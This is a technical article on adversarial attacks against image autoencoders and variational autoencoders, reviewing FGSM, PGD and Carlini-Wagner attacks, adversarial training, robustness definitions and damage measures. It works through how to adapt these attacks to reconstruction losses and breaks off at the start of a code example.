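# Adversarial training of image autoencoders: how well it protects against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks

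## Autoencoders, adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers use autoencoders to remove noise, fill in missing parts of a picture and produce compact representations for other programs. Like image classifiers, autoencoders can fail badly on an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, the developer generates such inputs during training and fits the network to them. Researchers developed both the attacks and the defence on classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

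### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a latent code $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns the code into a reconstruction $D(z)$. Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The image consists of 784 pixel values, which we can scale to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If the latent code has 20 numbers, the encoder keeps one number for every 39 pixels or so. It has no room to copy the image, so the code has to hold what distinguishes one digit from another and drop the rest. Training minimises a reconstruction loss, most simply the squared error

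$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

averaged over the training images. Nobody has to label the data, because each image is its own target.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. In the usual version the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate of the code, so a 20-number code needs 40 outputs. The network then draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and passes $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ to the decoder. Because the randomness sits in $\epsilon$ alone, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay inside an ordinary differentiable formula and gradient descent can still adjust the encoder. Training maximises

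$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images and $p(z)$ is a fixed prior, normally a standard Gaussian.

The expectation on the left measures reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it is again the negative squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For Gaussians it has the closed form $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. If the divergence is zero for every image, all images share the same distribution of codes, so the code carries no information about the input. Training a VAE therefore has to balance keeping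 codes distinct enough to rebuild the image against keeping them close to the prior.

### Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model fails on it. For a classifier, the attacker starts from an image $x$ that the model labels correctly and looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ such that the model mislabels $x + \delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

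"Small" needs a unit, and two norms dominate the literature. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank two changes in opposite order. Changing every one of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

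The perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. It is hard to interpret without the norm and the pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, "$\varepsilon = 8$" normally refers to pixel values from 0 to 255, so on the 0-to-1 scale it is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values by this full L-infinity budget gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that is common for the same images. Neither norm exactly matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) make this point in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and do not choose a best norm.

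They also assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, using the same backpropagation that computes gradients for the weights during training. An attacker without this access can still train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target, so white-box access is less of an advantage than it sounds.

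### Three attacks in their classifier form

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, designed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for speed. Earlier attacks solved an expensive optimisation problem for each image, which made training on their output impractical. FGSM needs one gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

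Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the training loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Implementations then clip the result to valid pixel values, a step that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because of how linear models behave. If a model's output is $w^\top x$, the most damaging change under an L-infinity limit is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ the number of pixels. This shift grows with $n$ even though the limit per pixel stays fixed, so many tiny changes can add up to a big one in a large image. FGSM is exact for logistic regression and approximate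 for deep networks, though the approximation is often good enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

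The step size is $\alpha$, the set of allowed perturbations is $S$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity budget, projecting means clipping the total change at each pixel to $\pm\varepsilon$. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image is the same as FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether PGD comes close to the worst perturbation in the budget by running it from 100,000 random starting points on individual test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is experimental and comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and they allow that isolated worse perturbations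 may exist.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. It fixes the failure and searches for the smallest change that produces it. In the L2 version the attacker picks a target class $t$ and solves

$$\min_\delta\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta) \quad\text{with}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The function $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of class $t$, so it is zero or negative when the classifier picks the target. Logits are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Because $f$ has a floor of $-\kappa$, the attacker can seek a more confident mistake by raising $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much weight success gets relative to distance. The attack fails if $c$ is too small and changes the image more than necessary if $c$ is too large, so Carlini and Wagner run a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works,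 with thousands of gradient steps at each value. They also write $x + \delta$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimise over $w$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$. The quality of the examples found differed by a factor of three between the best version and the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss favoured in earlier work. They built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image tested, so the 0.5% figure reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

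FGSM and PGD fix a budget, and their results are reported as how often the model fails within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no budget, so it will nearly always succeed eventually, and a more robust model is one with a larger average distance between the original and adversarial images. Tables in the literature obscure this difference when they present Carlini-Wagner results from attacks that don't search for the smallest L2 change. The "CW" rows in Mądry and colleagues come from PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) likewise reports a 30-step version under the L-infinity norm.

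### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner step of adversarial training finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In practice, a developer takes a batch of training images, perturbs them to attack the current network, and makes a gradient update on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. The attack is run again for the next batch because the weights have changed and old perturbations may no longer work.

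Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for the outer step, even though that perturbation depends on the weights. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. If the true inner maximum is small, no perturbation within the budget can do much harm. However, an attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under a weak attack is weak evidence of robustness.

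In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, which they regenerated continually against the current model. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation. But Goodfellow and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network with the same attack they had trained it on, and its average confidence on the examples it misclassified was 81.4%. Training on one-step examples can also collapse, a fault known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still reports it in half the runs of its unprotected baseline.

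Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps per training image, their large network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points higher. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked.

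### Where adversarially trained classifiers stand

Robust accuracy on the standard tests has improved since then, but slowly. The RobustBench leaderboard re-tests published defences with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Its best CIFAR-10 classifier, a 2024 model trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy under the 8/255 L-infinity budget and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. A network with ordinary training scored 0.0% under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close enough to the original 45.8% to suggest that the early gain was genuine. The runner-up's score was less reliable, falling from 75.28% to 73.10% under a targeted evaluation. On RobustBench's board for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy is only about 42.7%. Robust models also still lose accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*,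 Bunzel (2026) compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points. He also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

An increase from zero to nearly 74% is large, and a much smaller one on autoencoders would need an explanation. Part of the explanation may be that the min-max formula contains a label $y$, which an autoencoder does not have. The obvious substitute is the image to be reconstructed. But because a reconstruction degrades gradually instead of switching from right to wrong as a label does, researchers have to decide how much degradation counts as a failure.

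## Deciding what counts as a successful attack on an autoencoder

A classifier is robust at an image up to the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) looked for an equivalent for VAEs, where random noise in the encoder makes reconstructions of the same image differ slightly even without an attack.

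Their proposal is a threshold. Let $\hat{x}_0$ be the reconstruction that the decoder makes from the encoder's mean for the clean image, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ the noisy reconstruction after a perturbation $\delta$. The VAE is $r$-robust to $\delta$ if

$$p\big(\lVert \hat{x}_\delta - \hat{x}_0 \rVert_2 \le r\big) > 0.5,$$

which means that the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of where it was. The margin of robustness is then the radius around $x$ inside which this holds for every perturbation. The definition brings back a yes-or-no verdict, but only once the tester has picked $r$. In one MNIST experiment Camuto and colleagues used $r = 4$. On a digit of 784 pixels, that distance could be a grey haze of 0.14 over the whole image, or sixteen pixels that flip from black to white and close a gap in a stroke. Nor can the tester make $r$ as small as they like,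 since the encoder's noise alone would break the condition.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In a targeted attack on an autoencoder, the attacker slightly alters an image $x$ to try to make the autoencoder output a second image $x_t$ of the attacker's choice. An untargeted attack only has to spoil the reconstruction of $x$.

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a case where the attacker needs a specific target output. Two people share a VAE and send each other latent codes instead of images to save bandwidth. An attacker who has a copy of the VAE puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and encodes it, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. A saboteur who wants a denoiser to stop working doesn't need a target, and neither does an engineer who wants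 to know how badly a system can fail.

### Output attacks and latent attacks

The attacker also has to choose which layer to aim at. With a target, the two usual objectives are

$$\min_\delta\; \Delta\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\, x_t\big) + C\lVert\delta\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\delta\; \Delta\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_t)\big) + C\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is some distance and the constant $C$ sets the price of changing the input. The output attack, on the left, compares images, and the latent attack, on the right, compares codes. Without a target, the attacker maximises the distance from the clean result, normally within a fixed budget:

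$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \Delta\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\, D(E(x))\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \Delta\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big).$$

A latent attack is faster because it never runs the decoder. Kos and colleagues took 242 seconds to make a thousand adversarial house-number images with the latent attack and 895 seconds with the output attack. But the latent attack optimises only a proxy for the damage to the reconstruction. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives the intuition for using it anyway: the largest change in the code tends to move it outside the region of normal images, where the decoder works poorly. If the decoder's output doesn't depend on some direction in the code, though, even a large change in that direction does no harm.

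*LatentPoison* (2017) describes an attack in which the attacker edits the latent code rather than the input image. The attacker needs access to the channel between encoder and decoder, and a limit on changes to the input image does not apply.

### Measures of damage

The tester has to choose which two images to compare before choosing a distance measure. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, measure output distortion, which is the difference between the reconstructions of the attacked and clean images. The 2026 work on image detectors measures reconstruction error, the difference between the attacked image and its own reconstruction, because the detectors it studies use that difference. The two measures can rank autoencoders in opposite orders. An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly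 would have zero reconstruction error, but its output distortion would be as large as the perturbation. If an autoencoder removed the perturbation completely, it would have no output distortion, but its reconstruction error would include the whole perturbation.

The simplest distance is pixel error, usually in L2. It is easy to compute and close to the autoencoder's training loss, but it can give a blurred face and a different face the same score. Perceptual measures are designed to follow human judgement more closely. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from two images. The multi-scale structural similarity index (MS-SSIM) compares local structure at several resolutions. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) uses MS-SSIM on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the images are identical.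 Latent distance measures how far the code has moved, and for VAEs it is often a KL divergence between the two latent distributions. If the images have labels, a classifier can check whether the reconstruction has changed class. Many studies also rely on inspecting the images by eye.

An attack can optimise one distance and be scored by another. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran attacks that optimised L2, Wasserstein and cosine distances, and scored them all by L2 output distortion. On DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion model as its decoder, the attack using cosine distance caused the most L2 distortion. Optimising the reported measure therefore doesn't always produce the strongest attack by that measure.

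### The first experiments

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried to bring the output close to a target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. Matching the target's latent code worked. They measured the distance between codes with KL divergence for VAEs and L2 distance for ordinary autoencoders. They used MNIST and SVHN, a set of cropped photographs of house numbers.

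An attacker on a classifier can search for the value of $C$ at which the label just flips. An autoencoder outputs no label, so Tabacof and colleagues took 25 random pairs of original and target images and ran the attack on each pair at 100 values of $C$, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$. For every run they recorded how far the input had moved from the original and how far the reconstruction remained from the target. Moving the reconstruction closer to the target required a nearly proportional increase in input distortion, until the code matched the target's and the curve went flat. They had hoped for a sudden drop, where a small change in the input would drastically change the output. With perturbations of the size that misleads classifiers, the reconstructions hardly changed. VAEs resisted slightly better than ordinary autoencoders, and MNIST models much better than SVHN models.

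Kos and colleagues had more success with the output. They attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an extra network that judges whether the output looks real, and compared three methods:

- attach a classifier to the latent code and attack the classifier;
- attack the output through the VAE's own loss, with the target's reconstruction in place of the original image;
- match the latent code to the target's.

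Fooling the attached classifier overstated the attack's success, because the reconstructed images often did not change to the target digit. On MNIST, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.05% on clean digits to zero for nearly every target digit. Kos and colleagues then encoded each reconstruction again and classified the new code. When the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions were classified as a 4, whatever the source digit, but between 67% and 100% of them had changed class for eight of the nine source digits. The attack's success rate therefore depends on whether success means fooling the classifier, changing the digit or producing the intended digit.

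The latent attack did better on SVHN, where it turned about 85 of 100 images into convincing zeros, against about 5 for the output attack. The comparison is not quite fair because the latent attack's average perturbation was also larger (an L2 norm of 2.80 against 2.36), but the difference in size is much smaller than the difference in results. On CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the output attack gave slightly better pictures with a smaller perturbation. Kos and colleagues call the two attacks equally strong on MNIST, partly because the success rates for single target images agree to two decimals for all 90 pairs of digits. They attribute this agreement to the shared target images, but two attacks with different losses are unlikely to agree so exactly, and a copying error seems at least as likely.

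Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, summarise the trade-off in a single number. They plot the change to the input on the horizontal axis against the distance between the reconstruction and the target on the vertical axis. They rescale the axes so that the horizontal one ends at the distance between the original and target images, and the vertical one runs from the distance for the model's best reconstruction of the target up to the distance for its reconstruction of the unaltered original. The area under the curve is close to 1 for a model that resists attack and close to 0 for one that small changes can fool. Much of that area comes from perturbations that anyone would notice, so the score measures overall resistance more than resistance to subtle changes.

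They computed the area for 20 image pairs per dataset, with 51 values of $C$ and 128 repetitions at each value, across 72 combinations of dataset, model, code size and attacked layer. One model, DRAW, is a recurrent VAE that builds its picture in steps and can attend to one part of the image at a time. The table gives average areas multiplied by 100, and its DRAW results use 16 steps.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
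|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW without attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW with attention | 95 | 47 |

The choice of which layer to attack makes little difference for the two simpler models. DRAW without attention looks three times as resistant as the fully connected VAE if the tester attacks only the latent code, but this advantage disappears when the tester attacks the output. DRAW with attention still leads the fully connected VAE under the output attack, but by 20 points instead of the 70 under the latent attack. A tester who followed the 2016 result and tried only latent attacks would have overrated both DRAW models. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also name CelebA as the hardest dataset to attack, but by their averages over all attacks, MNIST was harder, at 47 against 40. CelebA leads only under latent attacks, by less than the margin of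 error.

### Resistance to a chosen target and resistance to damage

Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. Two years later, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues still found no attack that made an autoencoder reconstruct the target well without visibly changing the input. Both results concern targeted attacks and don't carry over to untargeted ones.

One reason for the contrast with classifiers is that an attacker can fool a classifier by pushing one number above the others, but has to get hundreds or thousands of pixel values roughly right together to make an autoencoder output a target image. Tabacof and colleagues also found that part of the contrast comes from how a classifier reports its result. The probability of the wrong class jumps suddenly as the perturbation grows, but the logits behind it rise in proportion to the perturbation, much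 as the autoencoder's output moves towards its target.

Even when a small targeted perturbation barely changes the reconstruction, a different perturbation of the same size may ruin it. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the code by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the code with respect to the pixels. An untargeted attacker can choose the direction that $J$ stretches most. A targeted attacker has to move the code towards $E(x_t)$, and the encoder may be barely sensitive in the direction that does this. If $J$ stretches the most sensitive direction by a factor of 10 and the direction that leads to the target by a factor of 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the code by 5 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

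The blurred reconstructions that Tabacof and colleagues reported in 2016 would have counted as damage in an untargeted test, though they give no measurement of it. They themselves say that an attack has worked if a slightly altered image ruins the autoencoder's reconstruction, but they set the blurring aside because they wanted a more dramatic effect.

We can conclude little from the early untargeted attacks. Kos and colleagues tried to maximise the latent distance without a perturbation budget. Because that distance has no upper limit, the optimiser usually produced images that no longer resembled the original. They also tried a one-step gradient attack on the output and checked 100 reconstructions by eye. The digit had changed in none for the VAE and two for the VAE-GAN, but a reconstruction can get much worse without turning into another digit.

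Camuto and colleagues later introduced a "maximum damage" attack, which pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean one within a limit on the perturbation. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still ranked the targeted latent attack as the best in the literature, but its experiments also included maximum damage. Untargeted tests can also be misleading if the attack is weak. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that gradients fade as they pass back through NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latent variables. An attack designed to compensate for this produced 38% to 57% more output distortion than the standard attacks within the same L-infinity limits.

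### When the measure changes the verdict

Earlier work had linked greater robustness in $\beta$-VAEs to larger values of $\beta$, the factor that multiplies the KL term of the training objective. Kuzina and colleagues tested this by training models with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 10 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For the targeted attack, they paired 50 reference images with 10 targets, giving 500 adversarial images. For the untargeted attack, they made six adversarial images for each reference.

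Each attack was measured in two ways. The latent measure, $\Omega$, is the sum of the symmetric KL divergences between the code distributions of the attacked and the reference images. The other measure uses MS-SSIM to compare the reconstructions. Larger values of $\beta$ made the encoder more robust as measured by $\Omega$. But even at large $\beta$, the reconstructions of the attacked images were closer to the target than to the reference, while the attacked inputs still looked like the reference. The results for the untargeted attack were similar.

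A likely explanation is that $\beta$ changes the scale of $\Omega$. The KL term pulls every code distribution towards the same prior, and the average divergence from the prior fell from 22.5 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 3.9 at $\beta = 10$. If all codes are closer together, an attack has less distance to cover between one image and another, so $\Omega$ shrinks whether or not the decoder has become harder to fool.

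The attack on NVAE shows the same split more clearly. Kuzina and colleagues attacked an NVAE trained on CelebA and varied how many of the top layers of latent variables they tried to match.

| Layers attacked | $\Omega$ | Similarity of reconstructions to the target's | Similarity of reconstructions to the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
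| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

In all four cases the attacked inputs stayed close to the reference images, with an average similarity of at least 0.97.

The attack on eight layers does by far the most damage as measured by $\Omega$, but the least as measured by the reconstructions. It is the only attack whose reconstructions are closer to the reference than to the target. Part of the rise in $\Omega$ may only reflect the number of latent variables it counts. The sample is also small, with 45 adversarial images.

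Camuto and colleagues reached a more favourable view of $\beta$ without relying on latent distance. Under maximum damage attacks on MNIST, models with a larger $\beta$ kept a higher likelihood for the original image and had larger margins of robustness. The two studies differ in dataset, attack and definition of failure, so they can both be right. A larger $\beta$ may reduce the worst damage to a reconstruction and still leave the model vulnerable to targeted attacks. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, report that this type of regularisation reduces reconstruction quality.

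### What a test has to state

A robustness figure for an autoencoder means little unless the tester states the attack's goal, the layer it targets, the norm, the perturbation budget and the measure of damage. The main studies differ on nearly all of these.

| Study | Goal | Layer | Norm and budget | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabacof and colleagues | Targeted | Latent | L2, no budget, 100 values of $C$ | L2 distance to target, plotted |
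| Kos and colleagues | Mainly targeted | Classifier on the code, output, latent | L2, no budget | Class of the reconstruction, the eye |
| Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues | Targeted | Latent, output | L2, no budget, 51 values of $C$ | Area under the trade-off curve |
| Camuto and colleagues | Untargeted | Output | L2, several limits | Likelihood of the original, margin for a chosen $r$ |
| Kuzina and colleagues | Both | Latent | At most 1, norm not specified | $\Omega$, MS-SSIM |
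| Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues | Untargeted | Latent, output | L-infinity, 0.025 to 0.30 depending on the model | L2 output distortion |

An evaluation could usefully specify an untargeted attack on the output, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and measure damage as the average L2 distance between clean and attacked reconstructions. It should also report the reconstruction error on clean images, because an autoencoder that returned the same grey average for every input would have zero output distortion under any attack.

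## Writing FGSM and Carlini-Wagner for an autoencoder

FGSM follows the gradient of a loss that includes the correct label, and Carlini-Wagner minimises a difference between logits. An autoencoder has no correct label or logits, so the attacker has to use some measure of the reconstruction instead. The most obvious measure can make FGSM return the clean image unaltered.

We write $G(x) = D(E(x))$ for the whole autoencoder. The formulas below are for attacks on the output, and replacing $G$ with the encoder $E$ gives the formulas for latent attacks.

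### FGSM with a reconstruction loss

The attacker can choose among three losses:

$$\ell_{\text{shift}} = \lVert G(x+\delta) - G(x)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{error}} = \lVert G(x+\delta) - x\rVert_2^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{target}} = \lVert G(x+\delta) - x_t\rVert_2^2.$$

The shift loss is the squared output distortion, the error loss compares the new reconstruction with the original image, and the target loss compares it with an image of the attacker's choice. The attacker computes the gradient at $\delta = 0$, takes its sign at each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$:

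$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell)\big).$$

For the target loss the plus becomes a minus, because the attacker wants that distance to shrink.

The shift loss looks like the natural choice for an untargeted attack, since it is the quantity that the tester will report. But its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{shift}} = 2J^\top\big(G(x+\delta) - G(x)\big),$$

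where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction with respect to the pixels. At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel, however sensitive the autoencoder is. The sign of zero is zero, and FGSM returns $x$. A tester who overlooks this will record an output distortion of exactly 0 and may take it for perfect robustness.

A toy autoencoder with two pixels makes this concrete. Suppose that near $x$ its Jacobian is

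$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

so a change in the first pixel comes out three times as large and a change in the second comes out half as large. The shift loss is then $9\delta_1^2 + 0.25\delta_2^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at the clean image. Changing the first pixel by 0.1 shifts the output by 0.3, but the slope at the bottom of the bowl is zero in every direction. PGD gets stuck in the same place if it starts from the clean image, and extra steps don't help. Latent distance has the same flaw, whether the attacker measures it in L2 or as a KL divergence, because any smooth distance from the clean result has its minimum there.

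### Starting away from the clean image

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with classifiers in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. To train on unlabeled images, they looked for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's current output. The divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs also has zero gradient at the clean image, so they used the power method, which starts from a small random displacement $d$, computes the gradient there and uses it as the new direction.

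For an autoencoder, the gradient at a small displacement $d$ is approximately $2J^\top J d$. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ most amplifies the components of $d$ along the directions that the autoencoder stretches most. In the two-pixel example, it multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 0.25, so if $d$ starts in a random direction, a single gradient increases the sensitive pixel's share relative to the other pixel by a factor of 36. Repeating the step would increase this ratio further.

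FGSM needs only one such gradient:

```
function fgsm(x, eps):
    r0 = G(x)                               # clean reconstruction, kept fixed
    d  = random sign per pixel * eps / 10   # small random start
    g  = gradient of sum((G(x + d) - r0)^2) with respect to d
    return clip(x + eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
```

The attack uses the random displacement only to compute the gradient. The final step starts from $x$ again, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$ unless it reaches black or white. Different random starts can give different perturbations, so a careful tester runs several and keeps the most damaging one. Random noise of size $\varepsilon$ is also a useful control. Kos and colleagues tried this on MNIST and found that noise as large as their adversarial perturbations did not change the reconstructions significantly.

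A VAE that samples its code can hide the zero gradient at $\delta = 0$, because the two reconstructions differ there if they use different noise. But averaged over the noise, the resulting gradient points towards images whose reconstructions vary more from sample to sample, which need not change the typical reconstruction. Using the encoder's mean for both images removes the noise and brings the zero gradient back, so the random start is still necessary.

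### The error against the original image

The error loss usually doesn't need a random start to avoid a zero gradient, because its gradient at the clean image is $2J^\top(G(x) - x)$ and real autoencoders never reconstruct an image perfectly. But the direction of the step then depends on the error the autoencoder already makes, which may have little to do with where it is most sensitive. Suppose the two-pixel autoencoder gets the first pixel exactly right and the second wrong by 0.1. The gradient is then $(0, 0.1)$, so FGSM doesn't change the first pixel, which is the sensitive one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it shifts the output by 0.05, while FGSM with the shift loss and a random start shifts it by 0.304.

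An imperfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful gradient either. The best linear autoencoder under squared error projects each image onto a flat subspace, as principal component analysis does. The error $G(x) - x$ is perpendicular to that subspace, and every change in the reconstruction lies within it, so $J^\top(G(x) - x)$ is zero however large the error. The same happens in a nonlinear autoencoder whenever the encoder finds the code that reconstructs $x$ best, because no small change in the code can then alter the squared error to first order. Trained encoders only approximate this code, but the gradient FGSM uses gets weaker as the approximation improves.

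Either flaw might help explain why the one-step output attack of Kos and colleagues changed almost no digits. A single step may also be too crude for a curved loss. A tester can tell these explanations apart by checking the size of the gradient before taking its sign, since the sign function turns numerical noise into a full-sized step.

The target loss has no such problem in practice, because the clean reconstruction is normally far from the target image.

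### Carlini-Wagner with a damage threshold

The classifier version of the attack minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ reaches zero once the classifier picks the attacker's class. For an autoencoder we need a function that reaches zero once the reconstruction is bad enough. If the tester counts an output distortion of $\tau$ as a failure, a suitable choice is

$$f_\tau(x') = \max\big(\tau^2 - \lVert G(x') - G(x)\rVert_2^2,\; 0\big).$$

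For a targeted attack the condition is that the reconstruction comes within a distance $\rho$ of the target's:

$$f_t(x') = \max\big(\lVert G(x') - G(x_t)\rVert_2^2 - \rho^2,\; 0\big).$$

The targeted formula uses $G(x_t)$ because the autoencoder may be unable to output $x_t$. Taking the maximum with zero stops rewarding the optimiser once the attack has done enough damage, so it can use its remaining steps to shrink the perturbation. The untargeted latent attack of Kos and colleagues usually failed because it had no such limit.

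Most published autoencoder attacks that resemble Carlini-Wagner, including those of Kos et al. and Gondim-Ribeiro et al., leave out the threshold. Without it, a binary search has no success condition to test. This is why Gondim-Ribeiro et al. had to summarise a whole curve of results for different values of their constant $C$, which plays the role of $1/c$.

With a threshold, the attack looks like this:

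```
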